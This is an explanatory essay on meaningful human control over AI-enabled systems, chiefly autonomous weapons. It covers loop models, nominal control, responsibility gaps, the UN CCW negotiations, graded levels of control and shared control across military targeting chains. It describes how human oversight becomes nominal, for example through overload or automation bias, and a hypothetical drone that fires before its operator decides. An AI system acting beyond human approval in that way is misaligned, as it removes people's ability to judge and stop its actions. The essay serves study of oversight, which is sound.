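# Where meaningful human control over AI-enabled systems lies, and how operator experience changes it

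## What is meaningful human control, and what is in dispute?

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people, and not only machines, govern and answer for what AI-enabled systems do. These systems include weapons, vehicles, decision aids and software agents in which AI does part of the sensing, judging or acting. Control is meaningful when the system's behavior responds to human reasons and someone can fairly be held responsible for that behavior. Few people in the debate object to this general requirement, but they disagree about which person must have control, when, and how much that person must know.

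The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Once activated, such a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, using its sensors and a stored description of what counts as a target. The person who activated it may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, when or where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. By contrast, the crew of a remotely piloted drone may make every decision about targets and force.

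### Where the phrase comes from

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase into the debate in 2013 when it called for meaningful human control "over individual attacks". Governments and other campaigners adopted the phrase but often dropped "over individual attacks", which made agreement easier but left open what humans were supposed to control.

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper by Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 for a United Nations meeting in April 2016, acknowledges that the word "meaningful" is loose and mostly signals that delegates still have to work out a definition together. Roff and Moyes started from two premises: that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control at all, and that someone who presses a fire button because a computer prompts it, without really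 understanding the situation, does not have meaningful control.

Roff and Moyes then identified four elements that strengthen human control over any technology. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its user should have accurate information about the goal, the machine and the surroundings. A person should act while that information is still current and be able to intervene in time. And people should know that they will face consequences for what they do or fail to do. Roff and Moyes wanted mechanisms for all four elements before, during and after a conflict, so control involves designers and trainers as well as whoever launches the weapon. They also allowed that, for systems faster than any human, the timely intervention might come from another system, and that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days. An intervention within picoseconds seems to count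 as human control only if people did their part much earlier.

In 2015, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a simpler definition of meaningful human control. It requires that people make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, that they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the use is lawful, and that testing and training have made the weapon controllable in practice.

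Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have since applied the phrase to self-driving cars, surgical robots and AI in general. Laws and policies often express a similar idea in other words. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment", and European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that a machine makes alone.

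### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Much of the discussion uses an engineering metaphor, the loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is in the loop when the system needs their approval for each action, on the loop when it acts by itself unless they veto the action, and out of the loop when they have no further part once the system has started.

The crew of an American Reaper drone is in the loop. A pilot flies the aircraft by live video, perhaps from thousands of kilometres away, while a sensor operator guides the weapons. A ship's missile defence may put its officer on the loop, because an incoming missile can leave enough time to veto an intercept but not to consider and approve one. With an anti-radar loitering munition, everyone is out of the loop after launch. The controller enters the intended target's radar signature beforehand. The drone then circles for up to two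 hours without a radio link and dives when it detects a match. Coding agents, which write and run software, can work in any of these ways. They may ask before each command, proceed while the user watches, or work unattended overnight.

The labels show when a person can act, but little about how well they do so. An operator in the loop may contribute only a click, while whoever chose the radar signature the munition seeks, its search area and its launch time may have spent days on those choices.

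The click is a case of nominal control, in which a person formally approves or supervises but lacks the time, knowledge or power to change the outcome. Drivers of automated cars often lack time. When the car asks them to take over, they need on average 8 to 15 seconds to understand what is going on around it, and a crash can happen within one second. In other cases the person lacks knowledge. An algorithm flagged the architect Eyal Weizman as a security threat, and he lost his visa waiver for the United States. The official who dealt with him did not know why he had been flagged, and told him that finding out would require fifteen years of his travel history. More time would not have helped the official. A reviewer who has enough time and knowledge still has only nominal control if the organisation overrules every refusal.

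Nominal control matters to treaty drafters because a state could use it to avoid a rule on autonomous weapons, by adding a confirmation button to a weapon and declaring that it is no longer autonomous. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) supported draft wording against this, under which a weapon that needs only nominal human input after activation still counts as autonomous.

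### Who answers for the harm

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for a related worry, that a machine could cause harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible. He starts from the ordinary idea that we hold people responsible for what they could foresee and control. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own behaviour, so at some point neither its maker nor its operator can foresee what it will do, and the usual grounds for blaming them no longer apply. Suppose a hospital retrains its triage program every night on new admissions, and the program comes to rank one kind of chest pain too low, and a patient dies. The engineers never wrote that rule, the managers had no way of spotting it, and the nurse saw only a number on a screen.

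Military lawyers tend to resist the conclusion. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), says in Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026) that the commander stays responsible for the lawful use of force, and that nobody can hold a machine accountable. Her account of the legal duty is hard to fault, but it doesn't fully answer Matthias, who asked whether the blame would be deserved. The law can always name a commander, but if that commander had only nominal control, naming them assigns responsibility without showing that they deserve blame. To address this, later philosophers proposed two conditions for human control. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, and tracing requires that the outcome can be traced to some person who understands the system. Neither condition requires a person to approve every use of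 force.

### What the control is for

Part of the disagreement is about what each word in "meaningful human control" means. In the narrow sense, which dominates the weapons debate, "meaningful" describes the control, the human is the operator, and the operator controls the system's output, such as a shot, braking or a diagnosis. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini's account of the operator's roles uses this narrow sense.

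The broad sense covers more people and more things to be controlled. The human might be a designer who controls the training data, a government that decides where AI may operate, or the person the system assesses. "Meaningful" might even describe the things people want to keep control of because they matter in a human life. For example, Warner Brothers signed a deal with Cinelytic, whose software advises on casting, budgets and which films to make. Someone might object that the studio now uses software to help decide which films are worth making. A better override button would not address that objection, because no operator has lost control of a machine.

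A second source of confusion is that people want human control for different reasons and seldom say which. Five reasons are common: safety and precision, responsibility and accountability, morality and dignity, democratic engagement and consent, and the stability of institutions. These reasons do not all require human control at the same point.

Where a person should control an automated gun that can recognise and fire on intruders at a military base's fence depends on what the control is for. If the purpose is safety, testing can settle the question. If trials show that sentries who approve each shot make more mistakes than the gun does alone, control belongs earlier, with whoever decides when the gun is live and keeps civilians off the ground in front of it. If the purpose is responsibility, the base needs an officer with a clear assignment and enough knowledge to deserve the blame, and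 that officer's decision may come hours before any shot. Accountability can require less, since a good explanation tool might be enough if people only need to learn why the gun fired. If the purpose is dignity, those who think it wrongs a person to die by a machine's decision want a human to make the last decision every time, presumably even if errors went up. If the purpose is consent, the villagers on the other side of the fence would like a say before the army installs anything. And if the purpose is public trust in the army, a sentry in a visible booth could be enough, whether or not the sentry can stop the gun.

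So an institution that cares mostly about appearances may be content with nominal control. The conflict between safety and dignity is more awkward, because two people can both ask for more human control at that fence and want opposite arrangements. The purposes also don't apply equally to every system. The dignity argument is a serious objection to a gun but a very weak one to an agent that edits files, so a conclusion about weapons that rests on dignity has almost no bearing on software.

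Experts do not share a vocabulary for meaningful human control. Between March and May 2024, researchers interviewed twelve experts from Australia and the Netherlands for two hours each. Four came from human factors (the study of how people work with machines), four from engineering and AI, three from philosophy and one from the military. The interviewers described eight systems, including an ordinary car, the Reaper, the anti-radar munition, a small drone that hunts for a particular face, and a propaganda agent for social media. They presented the systems three at a time and asked how two were alike and differed from the third. Each expert then scored all eight systems on every distinction he or she had drawn.

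The results, published in 2025, contained 156 distinctions. The researchers could sort 111 of them under 17 common headings, and another 26 came from only one expert each. No heading came up in all twelve interviews. On average, two experts shared less than a fifth of their distinctions. The most frequent topics were how autonomous the system is, how destructive it is, when the human exercises control, and whether the machine has a physical body. Scores diverged most on trust, training, moral sensitivity and whether the machine counts as a member of the team. Some experts found a robot that takes spoken-language orders more acceptable because it kept people closely involved, while others thought such orders were so loose that they could hide what the robot was really doing. Twelve experts, only one of them a soldier, cannot represent a whole field, and the researchers grouped the distinctions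 by hand. Still, each expert had more than ten years' experience, and all of them looked at the same eight descriptions.

### The United Nations talks

Diplomats have faced the same difficulty for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its member states decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a text. Campaigners still ask for "meaningful" control, but the negotiating drafts moved to other words. By the end of 2025, the expert group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), used "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

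"Context-appropriate" leaves room for disagreement about timing. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked delegations whether people must exercise control at the moment when a weapon selects and engages a target, or may sometimes do so indirectly, beforehand.

The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026, with the wording changed again, to "control and human judgement". A South Korean campaigner who attended recounts in OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다* that the United States led the push to put control first, backed by Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea. Egypt objected that control is meaningful only when judgement guides it, and that a state might claim to comply by fitting a safety device to the machine if control came first. Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil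 and China also wanted judgement first. They lost on the order, but Ireland and Norway secured an extra sentence saying that, however control works in a given case, human beings must judge what measures the law of war requires and carry them out.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists other cuts from the last days, including references to design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Much of this belongs to the first of Roff and Moyes's four elements. The report from the talks still includes measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, as In den Bosch told the next meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). At the same meeting, Russia said that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. Türkiye had already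 said at the September session, according to a United Nations transcript, that it does not read the text as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

In October the General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations on new rules. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, according to allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons*. The treaty's review conference in Geneva then settled for less than that. On 21 November 2026 it gave the expert group two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The mandate avoids the word "negotiate" because some delegations would not accept it. The drafters begin with a phrase that all governments have accepted but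 already interpret in different ways.

Two questions remain open, both in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and in other fields. The first is whether control lies in a person's decision in each case, in the decisions many people make over a system's life, or in repeated interactions between people and machines. The second is how operators' experience changes that control. The international campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) calls users' working understanding of a system a key component of meaningful human control, and people gain much of that understanding by using it. But an operator who has approved a thousand harmless requests may no longer read each new one before approving it.

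## Is control found in the decision to act in each case?

The oldest answer in the weapons debate is that control lies with a person who judges each attack before it happens. Article 36 meant this when it asked for control "over individual attacks". A coding agent that waits for its user to approve every command applies the same idea, though almost all the arguments for that idea come from the debate about weapons.

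### Why each attack needs its own judgement

The legal argument starts from the principle that the law of war binds people, not machines. Suppose engineers program a weapon to fire at heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles. According to Richard Moyes's background paper for Article 36 (2016), the weapon runs a process rather than applying the law, and a commander has to anticipate what that process will do and judge whether the attack is lawful.

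Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the people who plan or decide on an attack must verify the target, choose the means and, in some circumstances, call the attack off. The target must also offer a military advantage at the time, and a bridge that tanks were crossing on Monday may offer none by Thursday. Moyes concludes that a person must judge each target in its own circumstances, and that nobody can write this judgment into software in advance.

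An attack can include several strikes on several objects, as long as it is limited in time and space. Without those limits, a commander could approve a huge operation because its expected overall result seemed acceptable, even though some of its strikes would be unlawful by themselves. Moyes worries that autonomous weapons will encourage this. If a weapon can search a province for a month, its users will be tempted to treat the whole month as one attack and judge it only once.

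The permissible size of an attack is a matter of degree. In equally complex surroundings, a commander has less control over a weapon that searches a larger area or for longer, because people and vehicles come and go and the commander's own aims may change. But a large stretch of open sea may be easier to judge than a small area of land. The demand is therefore more flexible than the slogan suggests, but it gives treaty drafters no fixed limit to write down. Moyes also concedes that existing law does not clearly impose a narrow limit on what these weapons may do.

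In 2011, British military doctrine described an unmanned aircraft that looks for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, and called it "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire by itself. The doctrine held that this would be legal if the system properly assessed principles such as proportionality, the rule that expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Article 36 objected in 2013 that proportionality has no correct answer for software to find. Lawyers and governments disagree about what to weigh and how much harm is excessive, so someone has to make a moral judgement, and that person should be free to choose otherwise.

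### Three jobs for the person who decides

The legal argument shows that someone should judge, but it is less specific about that person's purpose. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, give the person three roles and count control as meaningful only if it fulfils all three.

The person's first role is as a "fail-safe actor" who stops a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians. In deliberate tests, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, which few people would do. So a person might catch some of a weapon's mistakes even if the weapon made fewer than soldiers do overall. But the same person may also stop the weapon when it is right, so the check may not help on balance.

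Second, the person is an "accountability attractor", someone a court could fairly convict if the attack turned out to be a war crime. This role would close the responsibility gap in criminal law, which usually requires intent or knowledge. Without such a person, a commander can plead that the weapon's error was unforeseeable, while the programmers and the officials who reviewed the weapon can say that they never chose the target. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject state compensation as a substitute, because paying for damage and punishing a crime serve different purposes.

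The third role is "moral agency enactor", which means that a person, not a machine, makes the decisions about life, limb and property. Amoroso and Tamburrini draw on the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who thinks that killing someone without any human decision fails to acknowledge the victim as a person. The philosopher Susanne Burri replies that a robot following its program doesn't disrespect its victim, just as a lion doesn't disrespect its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that Burri reduces a decision about a life to a check on whether the target is legitimate. That seems a fair reply to the lion comparison, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks any disrespect comes from the people who sent the robot.

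Unlike the third role, the first two carry over fairly well to civilian systems. A user who approves an agent's commands may catch a destructive one, and can be held responsible if they miss it.

### Levels of control, and rules for choosing between them

Amoroso and Tamburrini think that requiring a person to choose every target, everywhere, is too strict, because it might outlaw missile defences that hardly anyone objects to. They also reject a Dutch government position that control at the planning stage is enough, since a weapon could then roam freely after launch among civilians the planners never saw.

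Their alternative uses five levels of control, which they adapt from Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Sharkey is much stricter than they are about which levels are acceptable in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018).

| Level | What the program does | What the person does | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
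| 1 | Does not choose targets | Chooses the target and starts the attack | Ideal | Default |
| 2 | Offers a list of targets | Chooses from the list | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | Default |
| 3 | Picks a target | Must approve it first | Unacceptable | Exception, for example when planners have already chosen the target |
| 4 | Picks a target and attacks | Supervises and may veto | Unacceptable | Exception, for defence against objects only |
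| 5 | Picks targets and attacks within a preset mission | Nothing after activation | Unacceptable | Unacceptable, unless the limits of time and space are extremely tight |

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose if-then rules, which states would agree on internationally, to decide when an exception applies. The "if" part covers what the weapon is for, what it attacks, where it operates, and how it works, including whether it learns, loiters or moves in a swarm. The "then" part gives the level of control. Any weapon or use without an agreed rule stays at level 1 or 2.

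One of their sample rules is that if a weapon has a purely defensive function against objects and operates in a sufficiently structured setting, a person must supervise its choice of targets and be able to override it (level 4). MANTIS, a German system that shoots down incoming shells, would meet both conditions if it guarded a desert base under closed airspace. Its purpose is defensive, its targets are shells, and the closed airspace would leave little else for it to hit. If its software did not learn during use, nothing about how it works would call for stricter control. The operator could therefore let it fire, watch the screen and stop it if a friendly helicopter strayed into range. If the airspace were opened to airliners, or the guns were turned on people approaching the gate, the rule would no longer apply and the stricter default would return.

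The same scheme is much stricter for the Harpy NG, an Israeli munition that can search for radars for up to nine hours. During that time the enemy may move a radar next to a school. Because it can loiter that long, the Harpy moves back towards levels 1 and 2, even though it attacks equipment.

How to classify the cases in between depends largely on what counts as one decision. If an operator fires several missiles at a specific line of tanks, and the missiles coordinate which one hits which tank, Amoroso and Tamburrini put the whole salvo at level 1. But if the operator only draws a box on a map and a British Brimstone missile finds its own target inside it, they think the weapon has chosen the target, though they call the case borderline. An early Brimstone worked only in autonomous mode, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a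 version that let a person pick the target by laser.

Level 4 has a weakness even in the desert, because shells may arrive faster than anyone can follow. Amoroso and Tamburrini concede this in a footnote to an earlier report, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, and suggest special displays that use colour to show how closely each incoming object resembles a known projectile. Such a display could help an operator notice that the system as a whole is going wrong, but it could not give them time to judge every shell. The most important decision is therefore probably whether to switch the system on and leave it on.

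### What one decision needs

At the other levels, the view depends on whether the person really decides or only presses the fire button when prompted.

Sharkey explains the difference with a distinction from psychology. Fast, automatic reasoning is what people use to ride a bicycle. Slow, deliberate reasoning is what they need for a diplomatic decision, but it takes attention and memory, and stress or hurry easily disrupts it. The automatic kind starts first, and Sharkey lists four ways in which it can mislead someone who is judging a target:

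- It suppresses doubt, so an ambiguous figure quickly becomes a definite enemy.
- It invents causes and intentions. An operator who sees people loading rakes onto a truck may build a story in which the rakes are rifles.
- It favours belief, so an operator tends to accept the target that a computer suggests. This is automation bias.
- It ignores evidence that is absent. A man firing a rifle looks hostile until someone looks around and sees the wolf among his goats.

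For a decision to count, the operator therefore needs four things. The first is enough time for slow reasoning to overrule the first impression. The second is current information about the target and its surroundings, including why the software suggested this object. The third is enough understanding of the system to tell when the suggestion is likely to be wrong. The fourth is the power to refuse, which means a working way to stop the attack and the freedom to use it. Boardman and McNeish describe similar requirements in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, based on work by a NATO research team. They treat each as a matter of degree, and add that the person must be able to predict how the system will behave in different circumstances.

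Exceeding one of the four conditions does not make up for failing another. Even meeting all four does not guarantee control, because habit can dull an operator's attention however much time there is.

Sharkey's evidence against level 3 includes an experiment by M. L. Cummings in which people supervised Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer recommended the wrong course, operators who only had to approve its recommendation became significantly less accurate. Sharkey cites the US Army's Patriot system as evidence against level 4. During the Iraq war, it shot down a British and an American aircraft and killed three aircrew, which Sharkey blames on the demand for a quick veto.

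The evidence supports Sharkey's worry more clearly than his outright rejection of level 3. The Tomahawk experiment shows that people can follow a bad recommendation, but not that they would do so with an hour to spare and a duty to look for contrary evidence. Sharkey already allows for this at level 2, where an operator choosing from a ranked list may take the top option unless there is enough time and attention to consider the others. It would be reasonable to judge level 3 the same way. If the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed around a target that planners studied for days, approval may well be a real decision. Sharkey's objection to level 4 is harder to answer, because there the attack goes ahead if the operator is in doubt and hesitates.

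### Targets faster than reviewers

The war in Ukraine makes these requirements harder to meet. According to a 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a Ukrainian AI platform called Avengers analyses drone and camera feeds and identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. The platform does not fire weapons. People validate the targets and decide how to use scarce munitions, and Ukrainian officials insist that the software filters information for human judgement and does not replace it. The piece raises the question of when this validation stops being real, because exhausted analysts approve targets they can no longer check.

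Identifying 12,000 assets a week means one every 50 seconds, day and night. A single reviewer could not keep up, but twenty on duty at all times would have almost 17 minutes for each, which might be enough for many targets. The figure alone therefore does not prove that review has failed, and further steps remain between identifying an asset and attacking it. But the account also describes frontline units at 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength, and a process from detection to strike that has shrunk from days to minutes. Twenty rested analysts may be hard to find, and targets do not arrive at even intervals.

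The same account describes Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor that destroys incoming Russian drones without human approval for each one. During a mass attack, waiting for approval could lead to more deaths than it prevented. On the levels above, Octopus may qualify for the level 4 exception because it defends people against objects. Avengers sits at level 2 or 3, depending on how analysts use its output. Human judgement is therefore under the most strain where a person formally decides about each target, and Octopus may be easier to justify even though it skips that approval.

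With other weapons, nobody reviews individual targets. A weapons expert explains in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) that Ukraine can launch hundreds of its Hornet drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and let AI direct them to the Russian military targets they find. This resembles the Brimstone's box on a map, but on a far larger scale. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Zelenskyy's warning that AI might take the lead in battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

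The opinion piece concludes that accountability cannot rest on an operator's last click under fire, and that armies must build it into the whole process beforehand. It recommends reserving approval of each action for slow, high-stakes decisions.

### Does the demand amount to a ban?

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that requiring human control over each attack is a "ban in disguise". If control requires a person to take part in each attack, a fully autonomous weapon can never be under control, however carefully people use it. If weapons may be used only under such control, all fully autonomous weapons are ruled out. The requirement would also rule out systems that protect vehicles from incoming fire and some anti-missile defences.

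Some supporters of the demand openly seek a prohibition. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, a 2016 paper from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, asks for control over individual attacks and holds that only a prohibition on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee it. Wood's conclusion is not an objection for someone who wants that prohibition. Article 36 has since asked for something narrower. Its May 2024 submission called for a ban on systems that target people directly, and for a mixture of prohibitions and duties to keep the use of force under control (Article 36, 2024).

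Wood also suggests that a strict rule could cover ordinary weapons that scatter several warheads, because each warhead might count as a separate attack. This is less convincing, since Moyes had explicitly allowed one attack to include many strikes. Long-range artillery, another of Wood's examples, also poses little problem for the rule, because someone judged the target shortly before firing, even though the gunner can't steer the shell. Anti-tank mines are a better example for Wood, because a mine may lie in place for months and nobody judges the vehicle that finally sets it off.

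Existing defensive weapons remain the most serious difficulty for the individual-decision view. Amoroso and Tamburrini's exceptions cover weapons that a person supervises, but Wood points out that many defensive weapons work with no one in or on the loop. Supporters of the view must either give up these weapons or admit that, for some weapons, control comes from limits that people set before launch. Wood holds that this is true of autonomous weapons in general.

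### Slowing the system down

Defenders of the individual-decision view can say of Avengers that if analysts approve targets they cannot check, the army has lost control of those attacks. The overload is not evidence that someone else has control instead. An airport still needs its controllers when there are more aircraft than they can follow, so it holds some aircraft on the ground. The army could similarly send fewer targets to each analyst, hire more analysts or strike less often. If twenty analysts are on duty at all times and each needs an hour per target, they can check 3,360 targets a week, and on this view the army should attack no more than that.

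Amoroso and Tamburrini regard the slower pace as a benefit. Their rules would tie the speed of attacks to human thought and reaction times, except in some defensive uses, making it less likely that opposing machines start a conflict nobody intended. For a weapon like the Hornet, the corresponding step is to restrict it to a smaller area and a shorter search, until the commander can again say which targets the attack is meant to hit.

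This is a good answer to the claim that overload proves the view wrong. It is less reassuring for an army that is short of soldiers and whose enemy accepts no such limit, because any target awaiting review may be a gun that is still firing. Boardman and McNeish also note that live supervision is sometimes impossible, for instance when an enemy jams the radio link, and that control set in advance may then be the only kind available. A strict defender of individual decisions can consistently reply that an army should not launch an offensive weapon in those conditions. But following that rule would put the army at a military disadvantage, and no government has to follow it unless a treaty requires it.

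Whether a reviewer can slow down also depends on other people. Commanders, planners and engineers decide beforehand how many targets arrive in an hour, how many analysts share the work and what the software leaves off the list. An F-16 pilot similarly relies on others to choose and check a target before the pilot releases a bomb on it.

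## Is control shared among designers, commanders and operators?

In the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who spoke with more than fifty military practitioners, describes a mission in which the pilot decides little. An F-16 has to bomb a military compound at night, in heavy rain and under cloud. It carries JDAMs, bombs that steer themselves by satellite to a set of coordinates. Ekelhof asks what human control consists of in this mission, where most people would assume it exists because the pilot sits in the aircraft and releases the bombs by hand.

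### One bomb, step by step

Most of the decisions come before the pilot hears of the mission. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes how NATO makes them. The alliance's political council approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots, and a joint force commander turns its political aims into military tasks. Intelligence staff work out which targets matter, sometimes over many months, and check that each target does what they think it does. Other staff check each target against the law of war and the rules of engagement. A board that includes legal and political advisers then discusses the target, and the commander approves it, rejects it or suspends it if, for example, there is too little intelligence. Specialists also match a weapon to the target and estimate the harm to civilians.

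At the briefing, the pilot receives the results of this work: a description of the compound, its coordinates, the points the bombs should hit, the recommended weapons, the estimate of civilian harm and the weather forecast. The estimated harm is low, as long as the pilot keeps to the precautions the planners chose. The pilot can study all this but has to trust the people who prepared it.

The flight follows a cycle that air forces call find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. To find the compound, the pilot uses coordinates already in the system to fly within the bombs' range of it. Fixing a target normally means pointing sensors at it and identifying it. Here the cloud hides the compound, so the pilot relies on the aircraft's instruments, the bombs' guidance and the earlier checks by headquarters. Tracking takes no effort because the compound does not move, but the pilot cannot see whether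 anyone has arrived near it since the planners last looked.

The target step covers the legal questions and the risk to civilians and friendly troops. Intelligence officers, lawyers and the commander have already settled these, so the pilot only needs to load the coordinates and the angle and speed of impact. Because the expected civilian harm is low, the pilot can often strike without asking for approval in flight. To engage, the pilot waits for a computer to indicate the best moment and presses the release switch. The bombs then steer themselves to a place the pilot has probably never seen. Afterwards the pilot reports on the strike, but the pilot can see so little that other people may have to find out what the bombs did.

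The pilot never gathers intelligence or analyses the law. On missions against targets that appear at short notice, the pilot may know even less, sometimes not even the type of target.

### The organisation as the place to look

Ekelhof argues that the question should be how the military organisation makes sure that people control the critical decisions, rather than whether the F-16 pilot has meaningful control. Ekelhof finds either answer about the pilot defensible. One could say that the pilot lacks meaningful control, like the person in Article 36's example who fires because a computer prompts it, or that the pilot has it, because the pilot knows what the target is and what the weapon will do to it. But many of the critical decisions have no direct link to a weapon. When the commander approves the compound as a target, for instance, nobody may yet have considered which weapon to use.

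Ekelhof calls this distributed control. In the F-16 case, people still make the decisions, but many people are involved in making them. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* describes something different, "distributed agency", which arises between people and machines as they interact.

The F-16 case is a strong argument against looking for control only in the cockpit. It is a weaker argument against the view that each attack needs its own judgement, because a commander approved an attack on this compound, at these coordinates, for a stated purpose. Nobody approves each target in this way when a weapon searches an area and attacks objects that were not on a list. The case therefore shows that many people can share control over one attack, but not that shared control is enough without a judgement about the particular target.

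If a family takes shelter in the compound after the last check, the pilot will not see them, and the bombs will fall unless someone else notices and gets a message through. Ekelhof describes target preparation as continuous for this reason. Someone has to keep watching the compound after the commander has approved it as a target, which is easier with a fixed building than with a convoy.

Some evidence suggests that the earlier stages matter for civilians. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, examined recent battlefield experience and concluded that controls on the trigger pull alone would not protect civilians adequately. It recommended a safety net across targeting, policy and testing. Ekelhof also cites research on American drone missions in Pakistan and Afghanistan that found that reducing civilian casualties depends on the whole process, including planning and training, not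 only the aircraft.

Armies already divide control like this, but that does not make it a good standard. *Meaning-less Human Control* draws on a catalogue of 28 air defence systems and a closer study of four that were involved in failures. It concludes that everyday practice with such systems has made a reduced role for the operator seem acceptable, without governments openly deciding that it should be. Using current practice as the standard could excuse reducing the operator's role elsewhere in the same way.

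### Software further up the chain

Ekelhof describes targeting as a long series of steps, each of which limits the choices available at the next. Intelligence staff do perhaps 85 to 90 percent of the work, so software that sorts intelligence can matter more than software inside a weapon. A program that selects which images an analyst sees, or labels a figure "combatant", influences which targets reach the commander. Ekelhof thinks such software could strengthen human control by giving people a better picture of the battlefield, or weaken it if armies adopt it carelessly.

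Armies now use this kind of software widely. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) reports that Israel stores targets before a conflict in AI-enabled databases that track thousands of them, and that the United States uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to manage and partly automate its targeting work. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) reports that a Palantir executive called Maven "instrumental" to the American war effort in Iran.

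If a program of this kind had proposed the F-16's compound and labelled it a headquarters, the pilot would have trusted the commander, the commander would have trusted the analysts, and the analysts, with several hundred other proposals to review, might have trusted the label. All of them would have approved the attack, but perhaps none would have checked that the compound was a headquarters. Analysts and commanders can have nominal control as easily as pilots can.

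### What designers, commanders and operators decide

Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, traces control back to the people who build the weapon. A series of three articles in the journal *International Law Studies* covers designers, commanders and operators in turn, and Trabucco summarises it in *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, published by Just Security.

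Designers choose the type of machine learning, the training data, the software structure and the screen the operator will use. These choices have legal consequences. A system that learned from unrepresentative data may keep mistaking civilians for soldiers, and no order from a commander will correct that. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also requires states that have joined the protocol to review new weapons for legality, which they cannot do properly without examining the design. If lawyers are involved only at the end, engineers will already have settled some legal questions by default.

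Commanders decide whether to use the weapon and under what limits. They can confine it to an area, a period or a class of military objects. They are also responsible for training their units and for checking the system after updates. They need to know how the weapon tends to fail and in what conditions, although testing won't reveal all of this. They don't need to be able to write code, just as they don't need to know the physics of a bullet.

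Operators guide the weapon, observe it and stop an attack that is going wrong. Trabucco considers them essential but thinks that in some ways they have the "least amount" of control of the three groups. Before an operator starts work, other people have decided what the weapon can recognise, where it will look and what will appear on the screen. The weapon may then act faster than the operator can think, or do nothing for so many hours that the operator's attention fades.

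In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Trabucco imagines how this could go wrong. An AI-enabled Reaper finds enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote place, predicts that they will reach a residential area in 15 seconds, and requests permission to strike. The operator is still thinking when the drone fires with one second left, and six civilians die. Public discussion then turns to whether the operator had meaningful control. Trabucco would also ask about the developers and the planner who authorised the drone to strike in remote areas, since someone had allowed it to fire without an answer.

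Michael Santoro, a management professor who writes for the Modern War Institute, puts even more weight on design. His example is a report that links a threat to a white van. Any system that looks for the van, whether human or machine, will miss some real threats and flag some harmless vehicles, and reducing one kind of error increases the other. Santoro argues that the balance between them should be settled in advance as a matter of policy rather than improvised by an operator under fire.

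How much an operator can rely on an alert depends on earlier decisions by designers and commanders. Suppose, using invented numbers, that designers set a program to flag 90 percent of hostile vans and 5 percent of harmless ones. On a road where 500 of 1,000 vans are hostile, it flags 475, and about 95 percent of those are hostile. On a road where only 10 of 1,000 are hostile, it flags nearly 60, and only about 15 percent of those are hostile. The operator gets the same alert on both roads. The designers chose the threshold and the commander chose the road, so the operator can't know how likely a flagged van is to be hostile unless one of them has said how rare hostile vans are there. Trabucco notes that wording can also matter, since an operator may respond differently to a 95 percent chance that a target is hostile than to a 5 percent chance that it is not.

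Santoro would therefore have operators watch for signs that the whole system is failing, rather than second-guess each target. He anticipates the objection that battle is too unpredictable for software, and replies that a situation too strange for a well-trained model will probably be too strange for a rushed human as well. This is not entirely convincing, because a person who doesn't recognise a situation can hold fire and ask for help, whereas a program will do that only if its designers provided for it.

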